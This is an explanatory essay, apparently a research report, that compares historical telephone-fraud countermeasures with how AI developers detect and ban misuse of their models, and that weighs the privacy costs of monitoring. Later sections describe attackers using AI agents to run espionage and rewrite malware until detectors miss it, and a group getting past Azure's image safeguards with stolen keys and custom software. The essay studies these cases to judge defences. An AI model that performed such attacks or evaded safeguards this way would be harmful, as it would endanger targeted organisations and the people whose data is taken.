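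He was right that such equipment existed, at least as a design. Stein (1977), in *Toll fraud eliminator for telephone systems*, had patented a detector that sat near the caller's end of the circuit, before the network added its own tones. Any control tone there had to come from the caller, so the device would drop or block the call when it detected one. No investigator would have to identify the caller, the step that had made the Las Vegas cases so laborious.

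Whether it would have been cheaper is much less certain. In *Blue-box fraud prevention*, Therrien (1989) found drawbacks in several earlier inventions. Stein's required scanning every line for tones, and another made the network less useful to everyone else by restricting where an incoming call could go next. Therrien described his own device as simple and inexpensive, and one unit could monitor several trunks, but he wrote that complete control would require covering every analog toll trunk that used the tones. A blocking device also had to avoid cutting off innocent callers, because ordinary speech can contain the same pitches as control tones.

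Bell would have been buying blocking devices for trunks whose tone equipment it was about to remove. Ritchie and Menard already considered it expensive to have signaling equipment at each end of every voice channel. But Bell expected a fifth of the trunks between its long-distance switches to still lack CCIS in 1985, so blocking devices on the worst-affected routes would have been useful for years.

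Neither the phreak nor the patents give the cost of protecting the network, and AT&T did not publish what it spent on security staff for this kind of fraud. The phreak's figure of 95 to 98% is untested, and he had an interest in the answer because he had repeatedly offered to consult for AT&T. His claim is plausible for a limited stopgap in the late 1970s, but the patents don't show that Bell could have bought a cheap and reliable one when the fraud began. Blocking tones would also have hardened the existing system without redesigning it, because the switches would still have acted on any tone that got past the detectors.

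### The trust that remained

Out-of-band signaling stopped people from controlling the network with just a telephone, but anyone with access to the signaling network still could. SS7 inherited this arrangement and has no built-in way for one operator to verify that a message from another is legitimate. That seemed acceptable when the operators were a small number of large telephone companies, many of them state monopolies, but competition and mobile telephony later brought in many more.

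Mobile telephony also made the messages more sensitive. To deliver a call or a text, operators have to tell each other which network a phone is using and roughly where it is. Someone with access to SS7 can misuse these exchanges to track a phone or divert its text messages. In 2014, German security researchers publicly demonstrated both. In 2017, the operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had intercepted text messages containing security codes and used the codes to take money from German customers' bank accounts.

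Operators have since installed filters for suspicious messages, and regulators have tried to restrict who can send messages over the signaling network. In April 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, banned operators from leasing out "global titles", the addresses that identify senders and recipients on the network. Some operators had rented them to outside companies, whose customers could then send messages as if they were part of a British network. The ban applied immediately to new leases, and most existing leases had to end by April 2026. It covers only British addresses, so anyone who loses one can try to rent another from an operator in a different country.

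## What ended other kinds of telephone fraud?

Early mobile phones had much the same weakness as tone signaling. A phone identified itself by broadcasting two numbers, one for the handset and one for the account, and the network accepted any phone that sent a valid pair. In the 1990s, criminals in the United States picked up these numbers with radio scanners and programmed them into other phones. Calls from these clones appeared on the original customer's bill, and the carrier usually absorbed the cost.

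Fraud was the main reason to redesign how mobile phones identified themselves, though it had been a side issue in the redesign of telephone signaling. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) put the cost of cloning and a related fraud at about $800 million a year by 1995. It reported that technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated both by the end of the decade, with little sign that the criminals had moved to other kinds of mobile phone fraud.

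### Four answers to cloning

In "tumbling", a fraud related to cloning, a phone sent different identifying numbers on each call so that it looked like a new visitor from another network. Carriers nearly ended tumbling by checking that the numbers were valid before connecting the call, according to the RCR Wireless trade article *The Crime Defined*. The check didn't stop cloning, because a clone's numbers were genuine.

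Carriers then tried several overlapping measures. One was usage profiling, in which software learned each customer's calling pattern and flagged accounts that departed from it. This was monitoring, and it could detect a cloned phone only once someone was using it.

Some carriers also made customers enter a personal identification number (PIN) before a call. Bell Atlantic Nynex Mobile's reported fraud cases in New York fell by 80% between January and July 1995, but RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets* reports that they then rose again. Cloners had learned to pick up the PINs. They had also begun to copy numbers in one city and use them in another, where the customer's carrier might not learn of the calls until much later.

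Radio fingerprinting was harder to get around. Small manufacturing differences make each phone's transmitter slightly distinctive, so a computer could compare the signal with its record of the real phone and cut off a clone within seconds. *Fight cellular cloning with a fraud control system*, an Urgent Communications article, reports that one such system reduced fraud by up to 85% where carriers used it, though the figure seems to come from the companies involved. Fingerprinting was still a form of hardening, because phones went on broadcasting numbers that anyone could copy, and a clone could still work in areas without the equipment.

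The redesign was cryptographic authentication. Each phone held a secret key that the network also knew but the phone never transmitted. For each call, the phone used the key to compute a different reply, so a recording of one call couldn't be used to make another. In RCR Wireless' *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight*, Tom McClure of the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA) called this the best solution but warned that altering the switches and phones could take a carrier several years.

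PINs and fingerprinting were therefore stopgaps, and some carriers were already introducing their replacement, authentication. Bell Atlantic Nynex was selling phones capable of it while its customers were still entering PINs. Cellular One in Chicago introduced authentication with secret codes first and added fingerprinting later, presumably because customers with older phones still needed protection.

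### How much the fall in cloning proves

Policing grew at the same time. Los Angeles had about 1,800 arrests for cellular fraud in 1995, up from 500 in 1994, and a 90% conviction rate. In April 1998, Congress made it a crime to knowingly possess equipment configured for cloning, and prosecutors did not have to prove intent to defraud. The telephone companies had wanted a similar law for blue boxes.

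The new law came too late to explain most of the decline. According to CTIA figures reported in *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999), losses from all wireless fraud fell from more than $800 million at the end of 1996 to around $150 million in 1998. Federal convictions were also few. *Cellular Telephone Cloning* (Biderman, Blanchard et al., 2000), written for the US Sentencing Commission, examined a random half of the cases sentenced under the relevant statute in fiscal year 1998 and found 47 that involved cellular fraud, which implies fewer than a hundred nationwide. But most people convicted of cloning had made or distributed the phones, so each conviction may have prevented more fraud than arresting a single user would have.

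The $800 million that Clarke and colleagues attribute to cloning and tumbling is probably too high, since the CTIA's $800 million figure covers every kind of wireless fraud. Other mid-1990s estimates for cloning alone ranged from roughly $400 million, or half of all cellular fraud, to $650 million. By 1998, the CTIA's figure was $150 million, of which half, or $75 million, came from technical fraud such as cloning. Even with the lower starting estimates, that would be a fall of 80 to 90%.

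The later figures are uncertain too. RCR Wireless (1998) quotes a fraud manager at the carrier AirTouch who forecast that the industry would lose $450 million that year, three times the CTIA's eventual figure. Airtime was also getting cheaper, so the same number of fraudulent calls produced a smaller loss.

The hardest thing to check is whether fraudsters switched from cloning to other kinds of fraud. The obvious alternative was subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false identity and never pays. Losses from it were about $75 million in 1998, according to the CTIA's figures, far too little to have replaced the cloning losses. But Michelle Wheeler, who managed fraud products at Lightbridge, told Gregson that carriers could easily record subscription fraud as ordinary bad debt. Lightbridge sold tools against subscription fraud, so she had a reason to stress the problem,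 but she was right that an unpaid bill doesn't show whether the customer was a fraudster.

The totals also don't show how much of the fall was due to authentication, because carriers were adopting it alongside fingerprinting and moving to digital networks, where phones were harder to clone. There were clear signs that the stopgaps moved fraud from city to city and led thieves to steal PINs as well as numbers. McClure said in 1999 that the industry had the products to defeat cloning, but that some small carriers had no reason to buy them. He told Gregson that a carrier with a $2,000 problem would not want to spend $10,000 to solve it. These carriers' networks remained open to clones of other carriers' phones.

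### The case for removing opportunities

Ronald Clarke, who also worked on the British study of steering locks, is best known for the theory of situational crime prevention, which treats many crimes as a response to opportunity. The people who run a place, product or service can make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, instead of pursuing offenders or trying to reform them. The theory covers both hardening and redesign.

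Critics object that offenders still want the money, so they will commit the crime elsewhere. Clarke and others reply that the alternatives are often less convenient or less profitable, and that some offenders give up. The review by Guerette and Bowers supports this reply, since it found displacement in only a minority of cases. Removing an opportunity can also reduce other crimes that depended on it. At Rikers Island, a New York jail, a new telephone system stopped inmates from making fraudulent calls, and fights declined because there was less competition for the phones.

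A telephone company gave this objection as a reason not to alter the pay phones at the Port Authority Bus Terminal in Manhattan.

### The pay phones at the bus terminal

*Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal*, by Bichler and Clarke, describes a trade worth millions of dollars a year. From at least 1987, "hustlers" at the terminal sold cheap international calls, which they made with stolen calling-card numbers or through the telephone systems of unsuspecting businesses. Some banks of phones were reserved for particular countries. The hustlers sometimes worked in full view of police officers, who found it difficult to gather enough evidence for an arrest. Those who were arrested were often back the next day on bail.

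In 1990 the terminal's managers set up a task force, which hired consultants to study how people used the phones. The terminal had 347 phones, more than Pennsylvania Station and Grand Central combined, although each of those stations had far more commuters. A survey of over 300 commuters found that they mostly made short calls to home or the office, paying by coin or calling collect. The managers could therefore restrict international and card calls without inconveniencing commuters much.

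It took them several attempts:

- By the end of 1990 they had blocked direct international dialing. The hustlers left, but soon returned with another way to reach international lines, which federal rules did not allow the managers to block.
- They removed 90 phones by September 1991 and put gates around 110 others outside rush hours. The gates worked, but they were ugly, and staff had to put them up and take them down every day.
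- In March 1992 they tested software on 24 phones that blocked international calls and stopped callers from redialing through a business's telephone system. By June they had altered every phone, and they removed the gates.

Bichler and Clarke's study is a before-and-after comparison based mainly on monthly pay-phone revenue from October 1989 to December 1994. Revenue fell when the managers blocked direct international dialing, dropped sharply when the gates were installed, and declined slightly further after the software was in place. In the trial, calls longer than ten minutes fell from 713 in twelve days to 388, and calls longer than a hundred minutes fell from 92 to 48.

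The trial is weak evidence by itself. The consultant had chosen phones with high levels of suspected fraud, and the hustlers could have walked to an unaltered phone in the same building. It matters more that the fraud did not return when the gates came down, because the hustlers had come straight back after the first, incomplete block. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of fraud. The terminal had fewer phones by then, and its managers were carrying out a wider campaign against crime.

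To check for displacement, Bichler and Clarke looked at pay-phone revenue at the Port Authority's airports and the World Trade Center, and found no increase. They also found fewer news reports of toll fraud at the other big commuter stations. Neither check would have detected hustlers who scattered among ordinary street phones, and stolen card numbers still worked elsewhere because the redesign changed the terminal's phones but not the calling-card system. Still, the hustlers would have had trouble finding another place with the terminal's combination of shelter, customers and rows of idle phones. Clarke co-wrote both this study and the one on cloning, and he was the leading advocate of the theory being evaluated.

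The incentives to stop the fraud were weaker than in the cloning case, where the carriers bore the losses. The telephone companies at the terminal could generally pass the cost of fraud on to their customers, and the one that provided the pay phones initially resisted the change, which it said would cost $350,000. The Port Authority's success also reduced its own annual net profit from the phones, from about $2.6 million in 1990 to about $750,000 in 1994. Bichler and Clarke conclude that its managers acted out of pride, because they were humiliated to be running such a notorious building.

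### Signed calls that people still don't want

The third case is "spoofing", in which a caller falsifies the number on the recipient's screen, often to impersonate a bank or a government office. Many of these calls are robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice. In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to authenticate caller identification. The companies have been deploying the authentication technology for about five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). Trusty sits on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks.

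The system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, relies on digital signatures. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the caller's provider attaches a signed record of the calling number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The provider gives an A if it knows both the customer and the customer's right to use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it vouches for neither. The recipient's provider verifies the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block or label the call.

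The signatures work only on networks that carry calls using internet technology. Older networks often use SS7, the signaling system that replaced in-band tones, and a signature can be lost when a call passes through one. A call that crosses three networks, each with an 80% chance of supporting signatures, has only about a 50% chance of arriving signed.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on data from hundreds of providers that use the company's software, found that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company had recorded. TNS (2026), which also sells call-protection services, reports that in 2025, 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones, many of which still have older equipment.

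Complaints have fallen, though not steadily. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), from the Federal Trade Commission, gives these totals for unwanted calls:

| Fiscal year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million |

Authentication can't explain all of the decline, because robocall complaints peaked in fiscal 2017, two years before the law, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). The complaints are also unverified, and some people may have stopped reporting calls. Robocalls remain very common. The figure in YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) is an estimate by a company that sells call blocking, and it includes calls that people want. Scams and telemarketing make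 up nearly half of robocalls, according to Daut's *YouMail launches National Spam Reporting Center* (2026).

More coverage would help, but even with complete coverage, a valid signature would show only which provider vouched for the number, not whether the caller is honest. The FCC (2025) says that scammers have bypassed the protections by getting real numbers from internet-calling providers. The provider that signs a call also chooses its grade, and it may be earning money from the call. Among the ten providers whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls, TransNexus found that 71% of signed calls had an A. The grades are still somewhat useful to the recipient's provider, because robocalls made up 1.6% of all A-grade calls and 7.8% of C-grade ones.

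But the redesign has made policing easier, because a signature identifies the company that vouched for a call. The United States has about 471 million retail telephone connections, but fewer than 11,000 providers had filed the FCC's required plans against robocalls by April 2026. In an analysis submitted to the FCC, the telephone conferencing company ZipDX attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers.

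The FCC has therefore concentrated on providers. In May 2026 it proposed requiring each provider to investigate the companies that send it calls and act against those responsible for illegal calls. Providers would also have to ask these companies for any other names they had used in the previous three years, since a company that loses access can try to return under a new name. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November to bar several Chinese telecommunications firms from direct access to US numbers.

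## How do AI developers police the use of their models, and how well does it work?

The developer of a hosted AI model often can't tell who an abuser is, just as a telephone company looking for blue boxes often couldn't. But the developer knows far more about the offence than the telephone company did, because its logs contain the abuser's own instructions. Scammers ask for translations of the messages they send to victims, and propagandists ask for help with reports to their superiors. Developers have described many such cases since 2024. They have published much less about how they find abusers, and very little evidence of how many they miss.

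### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, divides the work into six steps:

1. The team picks up signs of abuse from automated tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, partners at other organisations and public sources.
2. Investigators review the activity to learn what the user was doing and how.
3. If the evidence allows, they work out who is behind it.
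4. They ban the accounts.
5. The company uses what they found to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards.
6. Where relevant, it shares the findings with governments, partners and the public.

Classifiers usually label one request or response at a time, so they can miss abuse spread across many messages that each look harmless. For example, one comment praising a think tank breaks no obvious rule, but a thousand from one office might be a propaganda campaign. Anthropic has therefore also used models to summarise individual conversations and then look for patterns across an account's summaries.

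The case reports show that OpenAI's investigators could tell from the logs which language a user wrote in, roughly where the connection came from, what the user asked for and what the model replied. In one case, because OpenAI had kept the model's response, they could compare the French caption on a TikTok video with the translation that ChatGPT had supplied. The caption contained a grammatical error that the translation did not, which suggested that someone had transcribed the caption from the soundtrack.

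The reports refer to "clusters" and "networks" of accounts without listing the technical signals that connect them. The evidence they publish is mostly behavioural, such as two users promoting the same obscure institute, or one user's logos appearing on channels that carry another user's text. Language is less of an obstacle for investigators than it used to be. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes how investigators used AI translation tools to follow a job scam whose operators wrote in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole.

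Developers' published accounts give the least detail about how they keep banned users out. A developer could check identity documents, or limit how many accounts share a device or a payment card. After one ban in 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "took steps to make it harder for these actors to regain access", but did not specify them. The secrecy makes sense because the details would help the banned users, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the steps work.

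Simple barriers have not worked well. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but Russian propagandists got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is connecting from. Identity checks are harder to get around, but criminals have practice at it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that mass-produced verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. Such checks probably make it harder for banned users to return, but don't prevent it.

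### A fake institute and two false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on 25 August 2026, describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts on social media. The posts led OpenAI to the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia, and claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people.

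The institute's website was registered in February 2025, but archived copies show nothing published there before October, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The institute had therefore been publishing for perhaps ten months when OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI does not say when the accounts first used ChatGPT.

Few people saw the social media posts, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale that rates how far an influence campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Category Three requires some sign that a campaign has reached real communities, while a Category Two campaign is active on several platforms but hasn't reached those communities to any great extent.

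The ban had a limited effect because the operators had used ChatGPT for promotion, not for the website's articles. Two days after OpenAI's report, the site was still online, and the institute had denied being a sham. The institute had also used the report to improve its disguise slightly. OpenAI had pointed out that an article on migration, co-written by the policy analyst Kate Hooper, appeared under the name of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. The site then changed the credit to Hooper.

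OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that reached further. A Russian group secretly ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America, and used it mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Much of OpenAI's information came from the operators' own paperwork. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for unnamed superiors.

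The campaign was active by March 2026, when a fact-checker reported on a video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the campaign a 5, while few of the campaigns it tracks rate above a 1 or 2.

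That rating covers the whole campaign, not ChatGPT's contribution alone. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and to script audio recordings, but local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the centre's published research. OpenAI also had to check the operators' claims of success, which they had reason to exaggerate to their bosses.

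The other campaign came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized news sites. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated this campaign a 4. The operators also generated social media comments, which drew little attention.

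The campaign placed these articles over about fifteen months, from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI published its report in that last month, so either it closed the accounts only days before publishing, or articles kept appearing after the operators had lost access.

OpenAI found that false stories in established media generally reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Developers can easily recognise a flood of near-identical comments as abuse, but these stories are harder to catch because an ordinary freelance journalist might also ask a model to polish an article and draft an email to an editor.

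### Scams from Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The network's users invented romantic partners and investment experts, offered fake gambling bonuses, and posed as police officers demanding fines. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities.

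It gives no number of accounts or length of time. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Neither company could see the whole fraud, because the scammers prepared messages with ChatGPT, contacted their targets on messaging services such as WhatsApp, and moved the money through other channels.

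OpenAI had banned scammers who were probably in Cambodia several times before the Poipet case. It reported a romance-baiting scam in February 2025 (*Romance-baiting scam*, 2025), the job scam in six languages that June, and networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that October (*Scam operations*, 2025). The fake dating service that targeted Indonesian men and the Poipet case bring the total to five reports in about eighteen months. These reports don't establish that the same people kept coming back. Meta had traced activity related to the romance-baiting scam to a newly established compound, so growth in the industry could explain the pattern as well as returning users could.

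The threat of losing a ChatGPT account is also likely to be a weak deterrent, because some people typing the messages in Poipet may have had no choice. Users in the network kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine anyone's individual circumstances, but the material matched widespread reports of people lured by job offers and then forced to run scams. OpenAI concluded that effective disruption has to reach the criminal organisations as well as the scams.

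### Espionage, and how it spread

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organisations and had succeeded with a small number. Claude carried out most of the operation with only occasional human direction.

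The bans stopped those accounts, but the way of working spread. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, partly because anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. Its report for December 2025 to August 2026 includes several such operations:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority.
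- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and took personal data from an education company.
- Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to some 200 of its customers.

Anthropic banned accounts in these cases and shared what it had learned. But "disrupted" can mean many different outcomes, and in all three cases the attackers had already taken data. The bans may have prevented further theft, and warnings to victims may have limited the damage, but nobody can quantify either effect.

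The Russian group also showed how AI can weaken policing by others. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Detection used to force attackers into slow, expensive work, but Anthropic thinks automation may now let a capable group finish that work before defenders catch up.

Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published, which involved distillation, used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging, and consistent with Anthropic's view that the extra safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The same pattern would also appear if most attackers found the older models adequate, or if misuse of the newer ones was harder to detect.

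### When the account belongs to the victim

Some attackers avoid bans by using other people's accounts. A customer that builds on a model identifies its software with an API key, a secret code sent with each request. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Many customers accidentally expose their keys, often by leaving them in published code or applications.

In spring 2026 a politically motivated French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media. Over a month, using only stolen keys, the hacker took about 140,000 records from a campaign management service, including people's political opinions. The ShinyHunters suspects used one victim's key for around three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took all these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

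A stolen API key gives the attacker free computing power, and the activity appears in the logs as the owner's, just as calls from cloned mobile phones appeared on the owners' bills. Banning the account would punish the victim, so it is more useful to cancel the key and find out how it leaked. This does not prevent abuse of the next exposed key. Authentication like that used by mobile phones would help only if thieves could not also copy the secret it relies on from a customer's computer.

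### Microsoft goes to court

In 2024, stolen keys also led Microsoft to sue a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used customers' stolen keys and custom software to get past the service's safeguards and make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

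When Microsoft first sued, it could not name the defendants. By the end of February 2025, it had identified four of them through investigation and the court's discovery process, which lets a party demand evidence. They appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois but dropped its claims for the time being, to avoid complicating any criminal case. The lawsuit had therefore connected online aliases to real people, which a ban can't do.

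Microsoft's complaint separates people who supplied the tools and stolen keys from those who only used them. Shutting down one supplier could affect many users, which is why the telephone companies wanted a law against selling blue boxes. Microsoft relied partly on a similar law, which restricts trafficking in tools that bypass technical protections on copyrighted works.

Most of the defendants were outside the United States, however, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear the case. One reason it gave was that companies in Virginia manage the ".org" and ".net" web addresses the group had used. A judgment would still be difficult to enforce against someone in Iran. The suppliers also allegedly offered access to other companies' AI services, including Google's, so losing Azure would not have put them out of business. The complaint supports the claim that litigation can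 identify abusers, but a plaintiff's allegations can't establish whether litigation reduced the abuse.

### How much do developers miss?

Anthropic (2025) described its safety measures as "generally effective" but acknowledged that criminals keep looking for ways around them. Outsiders cannot check this from the published cases. The company chose those in its 2026 report because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical of misuse. Even a complete list of detected cases would leave out the undetected ones, which probably differ in important ways. For example, a group that asks ChatGPT to write reports for its leader about its crimes is easier to catch than one that asks only for translations.

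A developer might be able to estimate how much abuse it misses by using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the developer finds 200 scam networks using its model, and a messaging company independently finds 100, including 40 that the developer also found. The developer has found 40% of the messaging company's networks. If it has also found 40% of all such networks, there are 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 in total, and 240 of them are on neither list.

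The estimate would probably be too low, because a clumsy network is more likely to appear on both lists. The lists also have to be independent, and tips like the one from WhatsApp to OpenAI make them less so. Companies could address this by recording which of them found each network before they shared it. Investigators could instead examine a random sample of accounts, much as Greenstar scanned calls. But if one account in 100,000 belongs to a serious abuser, they would have to examine 100,000 accounts to expect to find one, and would intrude on many innocent people.

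A propaganda campaign's small audience is poor evidence that enforcement worked, since most propaganda fails even without enforcement. Influence can also be hard to recognise when a campaign joins a debate that real people are already having. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint, so if it became more common, it would be hard to tell how much the campaign had contributed.

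### What happened to one operation after its ban

The best outside evidence on repeat abuse concerns Stop News, OpenAI's name for the returning propaganda operation that wrote prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, a few months after Meta removed related Facebook accounts. VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, later studied the operation's output independently and found that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since the two companies' reports. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that, according to the agency, the operation had drawn few views and its websites seemed to have been inactive since December.

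The operation had not stopped. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes videos from January and June 2025 in which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia. The operators were using ChatGPT again, mainly for text, and apparently made the newsreader with another company's product. They had replaced still images with video. Enforcement seems to have changed their methods and perhaps slowed them down.

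The operation still had little success. As of August 2025, its main X account had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. Its most popular video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign of people sharing the videos or news organisations citing them. Since the operation was unpopular even with access to several AI tools, its small audience is weak evidence of the ban's effect.

VIGINUM's work also led OpenAI to lower its rating of the operation from Category Three to Category Two. OpenAI had chosen the higher rating largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The agency and other researchers found that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without the sites' knowledge. A developer can see what its own model produced, but it may need others to find out what happened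 to that material afterwards.

### The case for policing anyway

Developers still have reason to police the use of their models, because for many kinds of abuse no redesign is in prospect. Bell could put its control tones out of callers' reach without blocking any legitimate use, because callers had no legitimate reason to send them. But a scammer who asks for a flirtatious message in Indonesian wants the same thing as someone writing to a girlfriend in Jakarta, so a developer can't remove the first use from the model without removing the second. It can instead ban the scammer and leave other users' access intact, except for those it bans by mistake, though the monitoring reduces users' privacy.

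Policing can also start immediately, because a ban, unlike Bell's new signaling system, takes effect as soon as the developer decides on it. Finding the abuser may take much longer, as the month of attacks using stolen keys shows, but the developer can act on each discovery without rebuilding anything. The same investigators can handle cases as different as a fake institute and a scam compound, including kinds of abuse that no designer had thought of.

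What developers learn from policing their models may be more useful than the bans. OpenAI traced a few promotional posts to the whole Burke Institute, most of which did not depend on ChatGPT, and the Russian operators' internal reports revealed who was really running a research centre in Latin America. Anthropic's team learned that attackers were stealing its customers' keys, which shows the people who design access to Claude where that access is weak. If a filter had silently refused these users, they might have moved to another model before anyone knew what they were doing.

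Unlike AT&T with Greenstar, AI developers have mostly published what they find. This helps other companies recognise the same abuse and lets outsiders like VIGINUM test the developers' conclusions. But propagandists can also learn from these publications that OpenAI reads their internal reports, so the more careful ones may now write them somewhere else.

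## What does monitoring cost ordinary users?

To find a few abusers, a developer has to scan the conversations of everyone who uses its model, much as AT&T scanned millions of innocent calls under Greenstar. Most users lose some privacy without noticing. The developer closes some users' accounts by mistake, and police may visit a few users.

### Why most alarms are false

False alarms are common because serious abuse is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom are abusers, and its classifier catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 abusers and about 1,000 innocent people, so only about 8% of the flags are right.

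Even if the classifier caught all 100 abusers, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent users instead of 0.1%, nearly half the flags would be correct.

Human review can have a similar effect. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent people and confirm 90% of the abusers, they ban 81 abusers and 50 innocent people, so 62% of the bans are correct. But they also read the conversations of 1,000 people who did nothing wrong and let nine abusers go.

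A second signal, such as a payment card already linked to a banned account, can make flags more accurate without anyone reading users' messages. Suppose the first signal flags 90 abusers and about 1,000 innocent people. If 90% of those abusers but only 1% of the innocent people also show the second signal, 81 abusers and 10 innocent people remain, and 89% of the flags are right. This works only if the two signals fail for different reasons. A crime novelist's murder scene could easily trigger two classifiers that both detect violence. If 30% of the innocent people showed the second signal, 300 of them would remain and only 21% of the flags would be right.

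These rates are invented because developers publish almost nothing about the real ones. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of chatbot privacy, found that error rates for police referrals were almost entirely hidden from the public. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. With that many users, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 800,000 innocent people.

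### Bans that were mistakes, or may have been

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that a fault had "incorrectly suspended" some users' accounts, according to Pingoru (2026), a site that copies companies' status logs. The company restored access the same day, but perhaps not for everyone. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a computer science student described losing an account that day and appealing for days without a reply. The ban came almost two hours after the log first listed the problem as resolved, so it may have had a different cause.

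Computer security workers seem especially likely to trigger false alarms, since defenders and attackers discuss the same things. In another forum post, *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, someone with 12 years' experience testing clients' systems described two warnings from OpenAI. The company withdrew the first after an appeal but upheld the second. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter wrote that OpenAI had closed an account used to screen CVs for security jobs. The CVs presumably described the candidates' work breaking into systems. Nobody has verified these claims, and a real attacker could make the same ones.

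The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI reportedly apologised and restored the account after 11 days, saying it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The article doesn't name the researcher or link to the apology, so this case is also hard to check.

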